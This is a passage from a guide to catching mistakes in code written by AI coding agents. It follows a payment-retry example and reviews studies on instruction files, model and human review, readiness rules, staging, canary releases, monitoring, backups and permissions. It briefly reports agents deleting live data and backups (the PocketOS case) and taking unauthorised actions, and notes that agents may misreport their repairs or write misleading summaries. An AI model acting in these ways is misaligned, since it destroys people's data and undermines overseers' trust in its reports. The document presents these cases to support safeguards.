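A specification usually covers one change, so many projects keep the rules that apply to every change in an instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The shop's file might include the rule that every retried payment must reuse the order's original idempotency key.

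Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 Python tasks, with and without such files. Files written by a model lowered success by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The same files raised costs by 20% to 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%.

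The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also read more code and ran more tests, but project overviews didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

These results may understate how much an instruction file helps when requests are unclear. For the 138 tasks from projects with developer-written instruction files, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each request as a detailed description with a precise specification, which left few missing requirements for the file to supply.

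In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks and also found that context files had no measurable effect on success. The experiment was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Khatri inspected patches that had narrowly failed and found mistakes in the implementation, not missing knowledge about the project. One context file did save time by warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

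An instruction file can also do harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a file that told them both to add idempotency keys and to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for keys. Codex added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the tests reflect his or her view that the task should take priority. Even so, a rule that would protect the shop's retry can break other work if it is worded too broadly.

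Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the instruction files of 268 everyday projects with 6,541 commits by agents. Where they could measure compliance, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others almost never.

Wording explains part of the variation in how often agents follow written rules. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a rule that required a marker comment in every changed function. Compliance ranged from 64% to 78% with Claude Opus 5, and from 17% to 72% with Claude Sonnet 5. If breaking a rule would cause serious problems, an automatic check is safer than an instruction.

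### Review by other models

Once the code passes its tests, another model can review it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 known bugs from 98 public projects and asked agents to review the changes that had introduced them. Claude Opus 5 did best, and its first five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the change and 64.2% of those found later. The second figure better indicates what an extra review adds, because those bugs had already escaped the project's own checks. On average, a review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes.

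Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from one large company's private projects. Agents are much better at finding bugs that are visible in the changed lines, and only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible there, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. The double charge would be hard to find for the same reason, because the changed lines contain an ordinary retry and the evidence that the retry is wrong is in the payment records.

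Some of the reviewing agents also trusted misleading descriptions of a change. If the coding agent writes in its summary that timed-out payments never went through, the reviewer may accept this without checking. Asking the reviewer to look for evidence against each listed assumption might help, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that. They found that a prompt encouraging more exploration raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more.

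That benchmark doesn't measure how often reviewers reject good code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Anthropic models review 90 patches that had passed their original tests. Stricter tests and a further check of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model ran at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. These are five of the nine combinations:

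| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |

Suppose 17 of every 100 patches that pass the tests are wrong. Opus at medium effort would let through about 8 wrong patches and 78 correct ones, reducing the share of wrong patches from 17% to 9%. That is good value at nine cents a patch, but not enough to replace other checks.

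Repeating the same review would add little. When the researchers had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time.

The reviewers may be better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model judged that the request didn't require the behaviour the failing test checked, so the reviewers may have been reasonable to accept some of them. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes automated review software.

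### Review by people

A human reviewer can catch assumptions that aren't visible in the code. Someone who has worked with payments may ask what happens when a reply goes missing, and the person who runs production knows how many copies of the checkout there are.

There is no comparable detection rate for people. Yang and colleagues credit human reviewers with finding 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, but only because they took half the bugs from problems found during review and half from problems found later. They also cite a controlled study in which experienced developers who received a model's review comments found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

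A written specification may not improve bug detection either. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports that it took more time and made reviewers more confident, but didn't make them better at finding bugs.

The field data measure how often people review agents' changes but don't measure how well they review them. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the agent-written changes merged in a sample of public projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes.

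But in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had run the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. That developer may share the misunderstanding behind the request. The user who asked for the payment retry would probably miss the double charge when reviewing the code.

### Fixed rules for production readiness

Some production problems are common enough that a program can check every project for them. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, November 2026) applies 50 rules to web applications built with two popular sets of tools. For example, the source code must not contain passwords, the service needs a health check, and security features must load before the pages they protect.

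For 44 of the rules, ProdPilot repairs violations with a fixed template or with values it finds in the project. It leaves the other six to the coding agent. After each repair, it reruns the check that found the problem, whether or not the agent reports success, and looks for any other rules the repair broke.

In a test on 23 sample projects, ProdPilot rejected 25 of 237 repairs reported as complete. In 21 cases the original problem remained, and in the other four the repair had broken another rule. A script, not a language model, made these reports, so the figures don't measure how often agents misreport their work. In ten trials with real agents, every repair passed on the first attempt.

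A project must meet three conditions before ProdPilot will release it:

- It breaks no critical rule.
- It scores at least 90 out of 100 on the rules overall.
- A statistical model, trained on real deployments, gives it a high enough chance of working.

The first condition is necessary because a project can break one critical rule, such as the ban on passwords in code, and still score above 90.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee that a project will run. Khalid and colleagues deployed 684 projects to a hosting service, and only 129 started and answered a health check. Projects in which the researchers had broken one more rule worked about as often as the others (18.3% versus 19.1%), perhaps because the real projects already broke an average of 14.8 rules each. The best predictor of whether a project would work was whether it built successfully. In an early trial of ProdPilot, the repairs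 raised a project's score but left the project unable to start, a fault that the researchers later corrected.

Fixed rules take few resources to run and give the same result every time, so they are useful for known problems. The shop could add a rule against keeping payment keys in memory, but only after somebody had recognised the danger.

### Rehearsing in a copy of production

A rehearsal environment, which developers usually call staging, reproduces production without serving real customers. It should have the same software versions, settings, permissions and number of copies. To test the retry there, the team could:

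1. Build the system from the submitted files and start three copies of the checkout.
2. Connect it to a fake payment service that records a charge and then drops the reply.
3. Send the first payment attempt to one copy and the retry to another.
4. Restart all three copies and try again.
5. Count the charges for each order.

This would expose both wrong assumptions. The fake service would show the double charge, and switching copies would show that the idempotency key is stored in only one copy's memory. Building from the submitted files and restarting would also expose the kinds of faults that FDE-Bench and InfraBench found in agents' deployments.

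A rehearsal on a copy of the production system can't reveal a problem that depends on something the copy lacks. If the fake payment service never records a charge before timing out, the rehearsal repeats the original test's mistake. Real customer data would make the copy more realistic, but it creates a privacy risk, and removing personal details may also remove the odd values that cause failures.

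The main drawbacks of a rehearsal environment are the extra machines and the work of keeping the copy of production up to date. If an engineer changes a production setting by hand and forgets to update the copy, later rehearsals will test the wrong system. The evidence for rehearsal environments is mostly practical experience, and existing research on coding agents doesn't measure how many of their errors one would catch.

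### Releasing to a small share of users first

In a gradual release, also called a canary release, the new version handles only some of the traffic at first. The team watches for problems before giving it more.

Suppose each request has a probability *f* of failing. It succeeds with probability 1 − *f*. If the requests are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

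1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of requests fail, 3,000 requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). For a failure rate of *f*, a team needs about 3/*f* requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If only one request in 10,000 fails, the same 3,000 requests have a 26% chance of including a failure, and the team would need about 30,000 to reach 95%.

Gradual releases are most useful for common failures. If the new retry fails on 5% of orders, a shop with 1,000 orders a day that sends 10% of them to the new version has a 99.4% chance of seeing a failure on the first day. About five customers would be affected that day, compared with 50 in a full release. If the retry fails on only 0.1% of orders, the same shop would need 30 days to collect 3,000 orders on the new version, enough for about a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

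The formula also holds only if the early requests resemble the later ones. Suppose the retry module schedules a second attempt for the following day by adding one to the day of the month. This works until the last day of the month, when it produces a date such as 31 June. If 30 of the month's 30,000 orders need a next-day retry on 30 June, all 30 fail, and the average failure rate for the month is 0.1%.

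A team that releases this version to everybody on 3 June has its 3,000 orders by the end of 5 June. The formula gives a 95% chance of seeing the error, but the real chance is zero because *f* is zero on those days. On 30 June, the rate is 3%, and 100 orders are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. The team could keep the release small until after the end of the month or set the clock forward in the rehearsal environment.

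### Monitoring

A gradual release helps only if somebody notices the failure. Ordinary monitoring tracks error messages, response times and memory use, so it would quickly reveal a checkout that crashes. But a double charge causes no error, because the second charge succeeds and the order looks paid.

The team therefore has to monitor the rule itself. This database query lists orders with more than one charge:

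```sql
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS charges
FROM payment_service_charges
GROUP BY order_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The data must come from the payment service. The shop's own database may show only one charge, since the reply confirming the first charge never arrived.

This kind of monitoring takes little effort to run once somebody has written the rule, but it detects harm only after a customer has paid twice. It also misses violations of any rule that nobody thought to monitor.

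### Rollback and backups

If the query finds double charges, the team can roll back to the previous version of the program. This stops the new retry from double-charging more customers, but it doesn't refund those who have already paid twice.

Rollback doesn't repair damaged data either. If the new version also shortened every stored delivery address to 40 characters, restoring the old version wouldn't recover the missing text. The old version may even fail if the new one has changed the format of the data it needs. To avoid this failure, developers often add the new format alongside the old one and remove the old format in a later release.

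Recovering lost data requires a backup, a separate copy made earlier. If the damage began on Monday and the team notices on Wednesday, restoring Sunday night's backup would recover the addresses but delete the orders placed since then. Copying only the original addresses from the backup is usually better. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and notices the problem after 40, every remaining backup may contain the shortened addresses.

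A backup doesn't help if the mistake that deletes the data also deletes the backup, as happened at PocketOS. It is safer to keep at least one copy that neither the agent nor the application can delete, and to practise restoring from it.

### Narrow permissions

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from a wrong assumption, even if no other check catches it. An agent working on the retry could use read access to the payment records to check whether timed-out payments went through. It doesn't need permission to charge cards, delete data or release its own changes.

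Written instructions are an unreliable safeguard, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. Requiring approval seems to work better, judging by the experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents*.

Narrow permissions take time to set up, and each request for approval interrupts someone. If the agent asks too often, people may start approving requests without reading them. Permissions also don't stop faulty code that a person approves and releases.

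### Which check for which problem?

In this table, "tested by experiment" means researchers have measured the check under controlled conditions, even if the results were weak. "Supported by field data" means the evidence comes from real projects or incidents, and "based on practice" means it comes from reasoning and engineering experience.

| Problem | Check | Evidence | Main result or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
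| Weak tests | One test for each stated rule | Tested by experiment | Misses rules that nobody stated |
| Weak tests | Review by another model | Tested by experiment | Finds many bugs, but can accept about half of the wrong patches that pass tests |
| Weak tests | Gradual release with monitoring | Based on practice | Misses rare, delayed and invisible failures |
| Unclear requirements | Specification with forbidden behaviour and edge cases | Tested by experiment | Far fewer failures on small tasks, but the result is uncertain |
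| Unclear requirements | Questions before coding | Tested by experiment | Large gains when the user knows the answers |
| Unclear requirements | Confirmed list of assumptions | Based on practice | Omits assumptions the agent doesn't notice |
| Unclear requirements | Instruction file | Tested by experiment | No clear gain in success, and higher costs in the largest test |
| Unclear requirements | Review by people | Based on practice | No reliable detection rate |
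| Unusual deployments | Fixed readiness rules | Tested by experiment | Catch known problems, but a compliant project may still not run |
| Unusual deployments | Rehearsal environment | Based on practice | Only as good as its resemblance to production |
| Unusual deployments | An engineer directing the agent | Tested by experiment | More tasks solved, but in a small trial with one engineer |
| All three | Asking permission before risky actions | Tested by experiment | Fewer unauthorised actions, but more interruptions |
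| All three | Narrow permissions | Supported by field data | Agents with broad access have deleted live data |
| All three | Rollback and separate backups | Based on practice | Rollback restores the program, and only backups can restore lost data |
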